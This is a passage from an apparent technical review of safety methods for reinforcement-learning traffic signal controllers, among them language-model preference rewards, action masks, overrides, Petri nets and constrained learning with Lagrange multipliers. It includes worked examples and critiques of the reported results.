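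The method starts by turning each traffic state into a caption with fixed fields, in a fixed order and with units. The fields cover:

- the current phase and how long it has lasted
- the queue and pressure on each approach
- average delay and throughput
- a low percentile of TTC, the number of harsh brakings and a flag for red-light risk
- the speed, acceleration and distance of the vehicle nearest the stop line

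A program fills in the fields, so the same traffic always produces the same caption. Chen and colleagues then pick pairs of captions, favouring pairs that differ clearly in congestion or safety, or that describe the same intersection a short time apart. The language model picks the better caption in each pair or picks neither, in which case Chen and colleagues discard the pair.

Next, a small neural network learns to give each state a score $r_\phi$ that reproduces these choices. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into scores. The probability that the language model prefers state 1 to state 2 is

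$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_\phi(1)-r_\phi(2))/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ sets how sharply the probability responds to a difference in scores. With $\tau = 1$, scores of 1.2 and 0.2 give a probability of 0.73. If the language model picked state 1, training raises the first score and lowers the second until the probability is closer to 1. All of this happens before the controller starts training, so the signal never has to wait for a language model to answer.

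**The danger mask.** The controller then trains on an ordinary efficiency reward, $r_{\text{ext}}$, plus the score:

$$r = r_{\text{ext}} + \lambda\,m\,r_\phi - \kappa\,(1-m)$$

The mask $m$ is normally 1. It drops to 0 if the 10th percentile of TTC is below a threshold, if the vehicle nearest the stop line is braking or accelerating too hard, or if the red-light flag is set. A penalty $\kappa$ then replaces the score. The weight $\lambda$ starts low and rises gradually, so the controller learns to move traffic before the score has much influence.

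With an efficiency reward of −12, a score of 2, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 and a $\kappa$ of 3, a safe state has a reward of −11 and a dangerous one has −15. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Chen and colleagues pull the average score towards zero, so many states have negative scores. If the score were −8 instead, the safe state would have a reward of −16 and the dangerous one would still have −15, so making bad traffic dangerous would raise the reward.

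A larger $\kappa$ ought to prevent this. However, Chen and colleagues normalise the efficiency reward, the score and the penalty separately, subtracting each one's running average and dividing by its standard deviation. Doubling $\kappa$ doubles the penalty, its average and its standard deviation, so the normalised penalty stays the same. If a share $p$ of all states is dangerous, the normalised gap between a safe and a dangerous state is

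$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

before the program clips extreme values. The gap is about 10 if 1 percent of states are dangerous, 3.3 if 10 percent are, and only 2 if half are. The penalty for each dangerous state is therefore weakest when dangerous and safe states are equally common. A very bad score can also be several standard deviations below average, so removing it could still outweigh the penalty in such traffic.

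The mask also misses some dangers. If 20 vehicles have a TTC and one of them is half a second from a collision, the 10th percentile may not change. The mask's formula also checks only the vehicle nearest the stop line, although Chen and colleagues describe the mask as reacting to clusters of harsh braking. The cars most likely to brake hard behind a queue are farther back.

### What C2T changed

The tests used road networks from Jinan (12 intersections), Hangzhou (16) and New York (196). Every signal had four phases, protected left turns, 30-second greens, 3 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds of all-red. The results, presumably in seconds, are averages over five random seeds.

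| Test | Travel time: baseline | Travel time: C2T | Waiting: baseline | Waiting: C2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan, period 1 | 62.3 | 56.1 | 21.5 | 19.4 |
| Jinan, period 2 | 58.9 | 53.0 | 19.7 | 17.9 |
| Hangzhou, period 1 | 71.4 | 65.1 | 24.2 | 22.0 |
| Hangzhou, period 2 | 68.1 | 62.4 | 23.1 | 21.1 |
| New York | 95.0 | 87.9 | 38.4 | 34.5 |
| Sudden fourfold demand | 105.0 | 96.8 | 44.2 | 40.1 |
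| Full 24-hour cycle | 78.5 | 72.2 | 29.4 | 26.9 |

Travel times fell by 7 to 10 percent in every test. Phase switching fell by about 14 percent in the demand-surge and 24-hour tests, so fewer drivers should meet a yellow light. In Jinan and Hangzhou, the lower percentiles of time-to-collision (TTC) rose and harsh braking became rarer. A score learned in Jinan also worked in Hangzhou without new labels, cutting travel time from 72.5 to 68.9.

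Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without the learned score, performance fell almost to the level of the efficiency reward alone. Removing the mask made TTC and harsh braking noticeably worse. According to the text, travel time improved slightly without the mask, but according to the chart caption, the full method was fastest. When they kept the mask but used a weaker score, safety still improved, but the efficiency gains shrank.

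This suggests that much of the safety comes from the mask and much of the speed from the language model's preferences. The mask requires only thresholds for TTC and acceleration and the red-light flag, so it can be used without a language model. Testing a controller with the mask's penalty and the ordinary efficiency reward would show how much safety the preferences add.

Another test varied the scoring network's inputs. The middle column shows how well its scores predicted the language model's choices, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

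| Information | Agreement with the language model | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 0.67 | 64.8 |
| Caption only | 0.73 | 63.1 |
| Numbers and caption | 0.78 | 61.9 |
| Shuffled fields or no units | 0.60 | 66.1 |
| Full C2T | 0.78 | 59.3 |

Travel time generally improved as agreement rose, so the structure of the captions seems to matter. But the last two methods both reached 0.78 agreement and still differ by 2.6 in travel time, which agreement can't explain. Even the best score missed a good part of the language model's judgement, which is only a stand-in for evidence from traffic engineers or crash records. The designers still influence the trade-off through the wording of the prompt. Chen and colleagues say that a different prompt could produce a controller that favours safety or efficiency, though their experiments used a single score.

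### Errors that training makes worse

A model with a moderate average error can still badly mislead a controller, because the controller picks the option with the best prediction. Suppose all seven of RECOSAM's phase programmes have a true safety cost of 10, and the predictions are off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3. The lowest of the seven predictions will average about 5.9. The controller picks that programme and appears to have cut the safety cost by 41 percent, although the true value is still 10. More training doesn't help, because the model gives the same wrong prediction whenever the same traffic returns.

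Testing a controller with the model that trained it would repeat any error in that model. In the extreme-value study, the same kind of model defined the reward and evaluated safety, so the drop from 242 risky cycles to about 40 is only a predicted one. The traffic data came from real video, but the new signal timings ran only in simulation, so no one observed how drivers would respond to them. Chan and colleagues likewise used one simulated intersection both to build RECOSAM and to test their controller.

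The controller can also create traffic unlike anything in the model's data. In Essa's best-fitting model, conflicts grow faster than the number of vehicles in the cycle, with an exponent of 1.239. If nothing else changes, splitting one cycle of 20 vehicles into two cycles of 10 lowers the predicted number of conflicts by 15 percent in that model and by 33 percent in the simpler one. Shorter reds also shrink the shock-wave area, which lowers the prediction further.

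The federal simulations produced the opposite result, with more conflicts at shorter cycles. Essa's formula may be accurate for the cycles in his video, where busy cycles differ from quiet ones mainly because more cars arrive, but that accuracy may not hold when a controller halves the cycle. His 222 observations are also few for a formula that has to cover every timing a controller might try. Researchers could reduce the problem by counting conflicts under the trained controller, adding those cycles to the data and refitting the formula.

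C2T has a more direct version of this weakness because Chen and colleagues judge safety by TTC and harsh braking, which are also built into the method. Both measures help determine which pairs the language model receives, appear in the captions, feed the scoring network as numbers and, in a narrower form, trigger the mask. An improvement in them shows that training worked, but it's weak evidence that the roads became safer in ways these measures don't capture.

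Percentiles make the judgement even harder. Suppose 5 of 40 encounters have a TTC of 1 second and the rest have at least 6 seconds. The 10th percentile is 1 second. If the controller adds 60 harmless encounters with long TTCs, the five dangerous ones make up only 5 percent of the total, and the 10th percentile rises to at least 6 seconds. A count of encounters below 1.5 seconds would stay at five, making the lack of improvement easier to see.

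C2T's safety tests also cover only rear-end encounters at signals with protected left turns. A stricter test would run the trained controller in SUMO with permitted turns and drivers who sometimes fail to yield, as Du and colleagues did, and count collisions. Neither the captions nor the mask contains a collision count, so the controller couldn't have learned to lower it directly.

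## Safety rules that correct or penalise the controller's choices

A safety term in the reward weighs conflicts against waiting time, so a controller will still cause a conflict whenever that saves enough waiting. Designers can instead forbid some choices outright, penalise the controller for breaking a written rule, or set a limit on conflicts that it has to learn to stay within.

### Limits outside the reward

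Engineers usually set some limits outside the reward, so the controller can't break them to shorten waits. Two crossing streams never get green together, a yellow and often an all-red interval separate one green from the next, and each green lasts at least a minimum time. Alsaqabi's controller, for example, keeps the greens in a fixed order and decides only how long each one lasts, with a minimum of 15 seconds.

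In *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Sabatelli (2022) describe a fuller set of limits for a SUMO model of an intersection in Lemgo, Germany. The signal has eight phases, and a graph defines which phase can follow which, and when. Switching from west–east to north–south traffic requires several seconds of red in all directions, so that the last cars can leave the middle of the intersection. One phase with a green light for pedestrians must last at least 10 seconds, so that nobody meets a red light halfway across.

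The limits prevent crossing conflicts between streams that would otherwise have green together, and most of those between the last cars of one phase and the first cars of the next. But a controller that stays within this graph does not guarantee safety, although they write that it does, because the phases can include "partially conflicting" movements. In one phase, all cars from the west and east have green, so left-turning drivers need a gap in the oncoming traffic. Another phase gives green only to cars from the west. Switching directly from the first phase to the second would create the yellow trap for drivers from the east who are waiting to turn left.

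Rear-end conflicts also remain. With a minimum green, the yellow can still appear when a car is too close to stop gently. An all-red interval protects drivers from someone who enters the intersection late, but it doesn't help when the car in front brakes hard.

### Overriding a choice or removing it

There are two ways to enforce such limits on a learned controller. With an override, the controller can request any phase, and a separate program replaces illegal requests. With a mask, the controller can choose only from the legal phases.

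Müller and Sabatelli trained five controllers with the mask and five with the override. With the override, an illegal request left the signal in its current phase, or moved it to the next one if the maximum green had expired. Two of the override controllers got stuck at a poor solution, while all five mask controllers learned well. The mask also sped up learning. Three mask controllers needed under 2.4 million steps to reach a level that three override controllers reached after about 4.3 million.

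The masked controllers scored better on the reward, which combined queues, stops and waiting. But among the best three controllers of each kind, the longest pedestrian waits averaged 18.7 seconds with masking and 14.1 seconds without it. The reward gave pedestrian waiting a quarter of the weight of vehicle waiting, and the controllers that learned better exploited this lower weight more.

A second mask blocked a legal but irritating sequence in which west–east traffic gets a red light and then another green before any other traffic gets a green. The sequence makes drivers brake needlessly, so blocking it might also reduce rear-end conflicts. Müller and Sabatelli added the mask to spare drivers stress and didn't count conflicts. The mask made the average score about 6 percent worse.

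### The Petri-net study

Sachweh, Haritz and Liebig (2024), in *Using Petri Nets as an Integrated Constraint Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, prevented conflicting greens with a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places. An action is legal only if the places it draws from hold the tokens it needs. Their net has a place called "Safe" that holds a single token. Turning a pair of lanes green takes the token, and turning the pair red returns it, so a second pair can't go green in the meantime. Engineers can check mathematically that two pairs are never green at once, which they couldn't easily do for a neural network.

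The researchers compared an ordinary Q-learning controller with one that uses the net while it learns. In the second controller, the "max" in the Q-learning update covers only the legal actions $A(s_{t+1})$:

$$r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a \in A(s_{t+1})} Q(s_{t+1},a)$$

Each kind of controller was trained with 256 combinations of reward weights, and the best two of each kind were kept. Over 200 simulated runs, the better controller with the net had an average wait of 6.56, compared with 7.24 for the better ordinary one. The better controller with the net also never chose an illegal action. About 35 and 39 percent of the two ordinary controllers' choices were illegal, but a program around the simulator blocked those choices and took no action instead.

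These percentages don't measure danger, because they count pointless requests as well as dangerous ones. The nine actions are turning each of four lane pairs green or red, and doing nothing. While one pair is green, the net makes seven of the nine illegal. Only three of these would create a second green, and the other four are pointless, such as turning a red light red. The best ordinary controllers also had no penalty for illegal requests, so making one was equivalent to doing nothing.

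Sachweh and colleagues show that building a rule into learning can shorten waits slightly by removing useless options from the controller's choices. They didn't measure the effect on conflicts. Their net has only red and green states, so yellow times would need a separate rule.

### SafeLight's left-turn rules

The safeguards described so far treat a permitted left turn as legal regardless of oncoming traffic. Du and colleagues added rules for this case. Their safety model, $\pi_H(s)$, applies the federal left-turn guidelines to the current traffic $s$ to determine whether an action is unsafe. They then tried several ways to make the controller avoid the actions that the model classed as unsafe.

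**SafeLight-Act**, the override mentioned earlier, turns the left-turn signal red when the controller chooses an unsafe permitted turn. The controller learns only to move traffic.

**SafeLight-Loss** leaves the action alone and changes the error that training tries to reduce:

$$J = \lambda_1 \sum_s P(s)\left[Q_{\text{target}}(s,a) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right]^2 + \lambda_2\, D_{KL}\!\left(\hat A(\pi_H(s))\,\|\,A(s,a;\theta)\right)$$

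The first part is the usual Q-learning error, averaged over traffic states, where $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters. The second part uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, to compare the controller's preferences, $A$, with those a safe controller would have, $\hat A$. $A$ contains each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the average value of the state, rescaled so that the actions' shares add up to 1. The divergence is zero if the two sets of shares match and grows as they differ more.

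Suppose the safe shares are 0.1 for a permitted turn and 0.9 for a protected one. If the controller's shares are 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) = 1.15. If training moves its shares to 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence falls to 0.12. The term is zero whenever the chosen action is already safe.

**SafeLight-R** puts the same divergence into the reward, which Du and colleagues print as

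$$\tilde R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\!\left(\hat A(\pi_H(s))\,\|\,A(s,a;\theta)\right)$$

They describe the added term as a penalty, but a divergence is never negative, so with a positive $\lambda$ the formula rewards the controller for being unsafe. With a reward of −20, a $\lambda$ of 10 and the divergence of 1.15, the printed formula gives −8.5, whereas a penalty would give −31.5. Either $\lambda$ is negative or the plus sign should be a minus. The low collision count suggests the program used the correct sign.

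The penalty also depends on the controller's own preferences, which change as it learns, so the same turn in the same traffic can have different rewards early and late in training. Du and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that this version converges.

SafeLight-S&R and SafeLight-S&Loss also feed the rules' output to the network as an extra input, through a small separate layer. This didn't seem to improve results. The network already received each vehicle's position and speed, so it could probably infer much of that output from them.

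### Why the penalty has to change the best policy

Du and colleagues liken the reward version to reward shaping, and cite a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell on the subject. Classical shaping gives a controller hints that speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. It assigns each state a potential $\Phi$ and adds

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

to each reward. Over an endless run with a bounded potential, these additions cancel in the same way as the change-in-waiting rewards do, and leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the starting state and not on what the controller does.

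Potential-based reward shaping would be useless for safety. Suppose a state with a dangerous permitted turn has a potential of −10, all other states have a potential of zero, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The controller loses 9 on entering the dangerous state and gains 10 on leaving it one decision later, which is worth 9 after discounting. The loss and gain cancel, so if the turn was the best choice for waiting time without shaping, it is still the best choice with shaping.

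SafeLight deducts reward each time the controller chooses a dangerous turn and never returns it, so the best policy can change to one with longer waits and fewer such turns. The designers want this change because the original reward was misspecified and its best policy included too many dangerous turns.

### Delay and collisions with the rules

Du and colleagues tested three variants at their invented intersection, with phases in any order. The figures are averages over ten runs.

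| Variant | What the rules change | Average delay | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLight-Act | The signal | 16.57 | 0.2 |
| SafeLight-Loss | The training error | 13.07 | 3.8 |
| SafeLight-R | The reward | 16.60 | 0.0 |

All three had far fewer collisions than the efficiency-only controller's 24.5 and shorter delays than the fixed-time plan's 27.38. The override and the reward version also had fewer collisions and shorter delays than the weighted reward.

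The override had two collisions in ten runs and the reward version had none, which is too small a difference to rank them. A signal with a true average of 0.3 collisions per run would still have about a 5 percent chance of having none in ten runs. The loss version had clearly more collisions, at 38, but also the shortest delay. Its weight $\lambda_2$ may have been low enough for savings in waiting to outweigh the safety term. If so, a higher weight would bring its results closer to those of the other two.

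The override applies to every decision, including those in traffic that the controller didn't encounter in training, which is an advantage these averages don't show. The reward version can still choose a dangerous turn if its network misjudges an unfamiliar situation. However, Du and colleagues warn that frequent corrections can make training with the override unstable, because the signal then does something other than what the controller chose.

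An override can also hold back turning drivers. Du and colleagues concluded that if oncoming traffic is continuous, these drivers get their green in the next protected phase. That phase always comes in a fixed cycle, but if the controller can choose phases in any order, it comes only when the controller picks it.

### Collisions that the override missed

Du and colleagues had expected the override to prevent every collision, but two kinds remained. In one, a left-turning car entered on green while an oncoming car entered on yellow. In the other, a car entered on yellow, was still in the intersection when its light turned red, and then conflicted with an opposing vehicle.

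The left-turn rules can't prevent either kind of collision, because they control whether a turn is permitted, not how long the yellow lasts or whether the intersection is clear before the next green. Du and colleagues leave rules for yellow and red times to future work. A longer all-red should prevent many collisions of the second kind. Preventing the first kind would require a protected turn, or drivers who wait to turn until the oncoming car has visibly begun to stop.

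In some situations, the override led to a collision that the reward version avoided. This may be because the penalty taught the controller to use permitted turns less in general, so fewer turning cars were in the way when the light changed.

The largest gap in SafeLight's rules is rear-end conflicts, because the rules cover only turning cars and the traffic they face. A controller could follow all of them and still show a yellow to a fast platoon every 15 seconds. The collision counts wouldn't reveal the rear-end risk, because the simulated drivers still kept a safe distance from the car ahead.

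### Blocking a badly timed yellow

A rule can address some of these rear-end conflicts by checking the dilemma zone before each change. *UCATSC* (Bodagala and Bodagala, 2026), a preprint by two independent researchers, presents such a rule for signals that detect traffic with cameras. Cameras measure speed and distance imperfectly, so the program estimates the probability that any approaching vehicle could neither stop comfortably nor clear the intersection in time, and starts a yellow only if that probability is below a threshold.

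Unlike a penalty on switching, the filter postpones only risky changes, and the wait for a safe moment should usually be very short. In the earlier example with a 4-second yellow, the zone was 10.5 metres long, and a car at 13.9 m/s crosses it in 0.8 seconds. With 600 vehicles an hour in each of four lanes, all four zones would be empty a little more than half the time.

But in heavy traffic there may always be a car in the zone, so drivers on the side street might never get a green. Bodagala and Bodagala therefore also limit how long any movement can go unserved. In a stress test without the safeguards against starvation, east–west traffic went up to 1,881 seconds without a green. With them, the time without a green stayed below the test's limit of 90 seconds. The two rules can conflict when the side street reaches its limit while a car is in the zone, and the guarantee holds only if some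 legal action satisfies both.

In the main SUMO tests, the versions with the filter had no dilemma-zone violations, while max-pressure control, a learned controller and a version without the filter all had some. This is partly by construction, because the filter checks for the same event that the test counts. The researchers say the result depends on their model and isn't a guarantee about crashes. Their program plans ahead with a traffic model instead of learning, but a similar filter could also restrict a learned controller whose sensors measured speeds.

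### Learning under a conflict limit

Some conflicts are unavoidable, since drivers have to brake behind a queue under any signal, so a rule that forbids them all would leave the controller with nothing to choose. Constrained learning sets a limit on their total instead. If $w_t$ is the waiting and $c_t$ the number of conflicts at decision $t$, the task is

$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t w_t\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

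*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the Lagrange multiplier method the most widely used way to solve such problems. The controller trains on the reward $-(w_t + \lambda c_t)$. Like the adjustable weight $b$ described earlier, the multiplier $\lambda$ rises while conflicts are above the limit and falls while they are below it. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, call the multiplier the "price" of breaking the limit.

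Suppose a controller can learn one of two behaviours, and the limit is 100 conflicts an hour. (For simplicity, the example ignores discounting.)

| Traffic | Behaviour | Waiting (vehicle-seconds per hour) | Conflicts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fast | 20,000 | 120 |
| Normal | Careful | 22,000 | 90 |
| Heavy | Fast | 40,000 | 160 |
| Heavy | Careful | 46,000 | 100 |

With a fixed weight of 70 per conflict, the total penalty in normal traffic is 28,400 for the fast behaviour and 28,300 for the careful one, so the controller learns to be careful. In heavy traffic, the total is 51,200 for the fast behaviour and 53,000 for the careful one, so the controller learns the fast behaviour, which exceeds the limit with 160 conflicts.

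The weight can instead be a multiplier that rises by 1 for each conflict above the limit and falls by 1 for each conflict below it. In heavy traffic, it starts at 70 and rises by 60 after the first hour, to 130. The total is then 60,800 for the current behaviour and 59,000 for the careful one, so the controller switches to the careful one. This produces exactly 100 conflicts, which is the limit, so the multiplier stays at 130.

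In normal traffic, the multiplier keeps cycling between 60 and 80. At 60, the controller is fast and has 120 conflicts in an hour, which raises the multiplier to 80. The controller is then careful for two hours, with 90 conflicts in each, and the multiplier drops to 70 and then back to 60. Conflicts average 100 an hour over the cycle, but if training stops when the multiplier is at 60, the resulting controller has 120.

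Real training changes behaviour more gradually, but it can oscillate in the same way. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) explains that the usual update depends only on the accumulated excess, so the multiplier is still high after conflicts have fallen. Adding terms for the current excess and its rate of change damps the oscillations. Part of the problem is more basic. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy under such limits may have to choose between actions at random, because no single fixed behaviour meets the limit exactly.

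Because the limit applies to an average, it also permits a few very dangerous moments within an hour. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, limits that must hold at every step are harder to learn and often need an external filter. After training, the multiplier is a fixed weight again, so traffic much heavier than in training can still push conflicts over the limit.

### Signals trained under limits

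Zhou, Nousch and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Traffic Signal Control via Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to a conflict limit. Their controller runs a simulated intersection with trams, buses and cars, and its reward combines passenger delay with pressure. The cost is 1 when a vehicle within 40 metres of the stop line brakes at the maximum of 9 m/s² as the light turns yellow, and 0 otherwise. One network learns the values $Q$ for the reward and another learns $Q_C$ for the cost, and the controller picks

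$$a = \arg\max_a\left[Q(s,a) - \lambda\,Q_C(s,a)\right]$$

Over ten simulated hours, this controller caused 48 emergency brakings, and a learned controller with a mask caused 76. The difference is 28, not the "22 fewer" given in the text. If these counts vary like crash counts, chance would typically produce a difference of about 11, so random traffic variation is unlikely to explain the gap, although another training run might give a different one.

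The comparison doesn't show that a multiplier works better than a mask at the same task. Zhou and colleagues don't say that their mask blocked switches to yellow when a car was close to the stop line, and a mask that did so should have prevented most of these braking events. The cost also wouldn't count the driver in the earlier switching example who had to brake at 6 m/s², or a driver who ran the red light instead of braking.

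*Constrained traffic signal control under competing public transport priority requests* (2025), a journal article from the same university in Dresden, adds limits on green times and on how often the signal can skip a phase. It reports shorter queues and less passenger delay than under other controllers, and concludes that the method "ensures traffic safety". A multiplier can't ensure safety, because it only pushes the average cost towards a limit.

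Satheesh and Powell (2025), in *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*, tested a learned multiplier against fixed penalty weights on networks of 12 to 48 intersections. They set limits on how long a light stays green and how many times in a row the signal skips a phase or a light. The controllers with the multiplier scored 10 to 13 percent higher on average than three other learning methods, and broke the limits less often in almost every case. The method that shares most of its algorithm with theirs was 12.6 percent behind, though some of that gap may come from the fixed weight they chose.

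These limits are more about fairness than safety, and they could increase conflicts. A signal that may not skip phases has to change more often, and each change adds a yellow light. Satheesh and Powell suspect that two of their limits made the controllers switch to poor phases too often. They tested in CityFlow, which has no yellow lights and doesn't compute conflicts, so the effect on braking is unknown.
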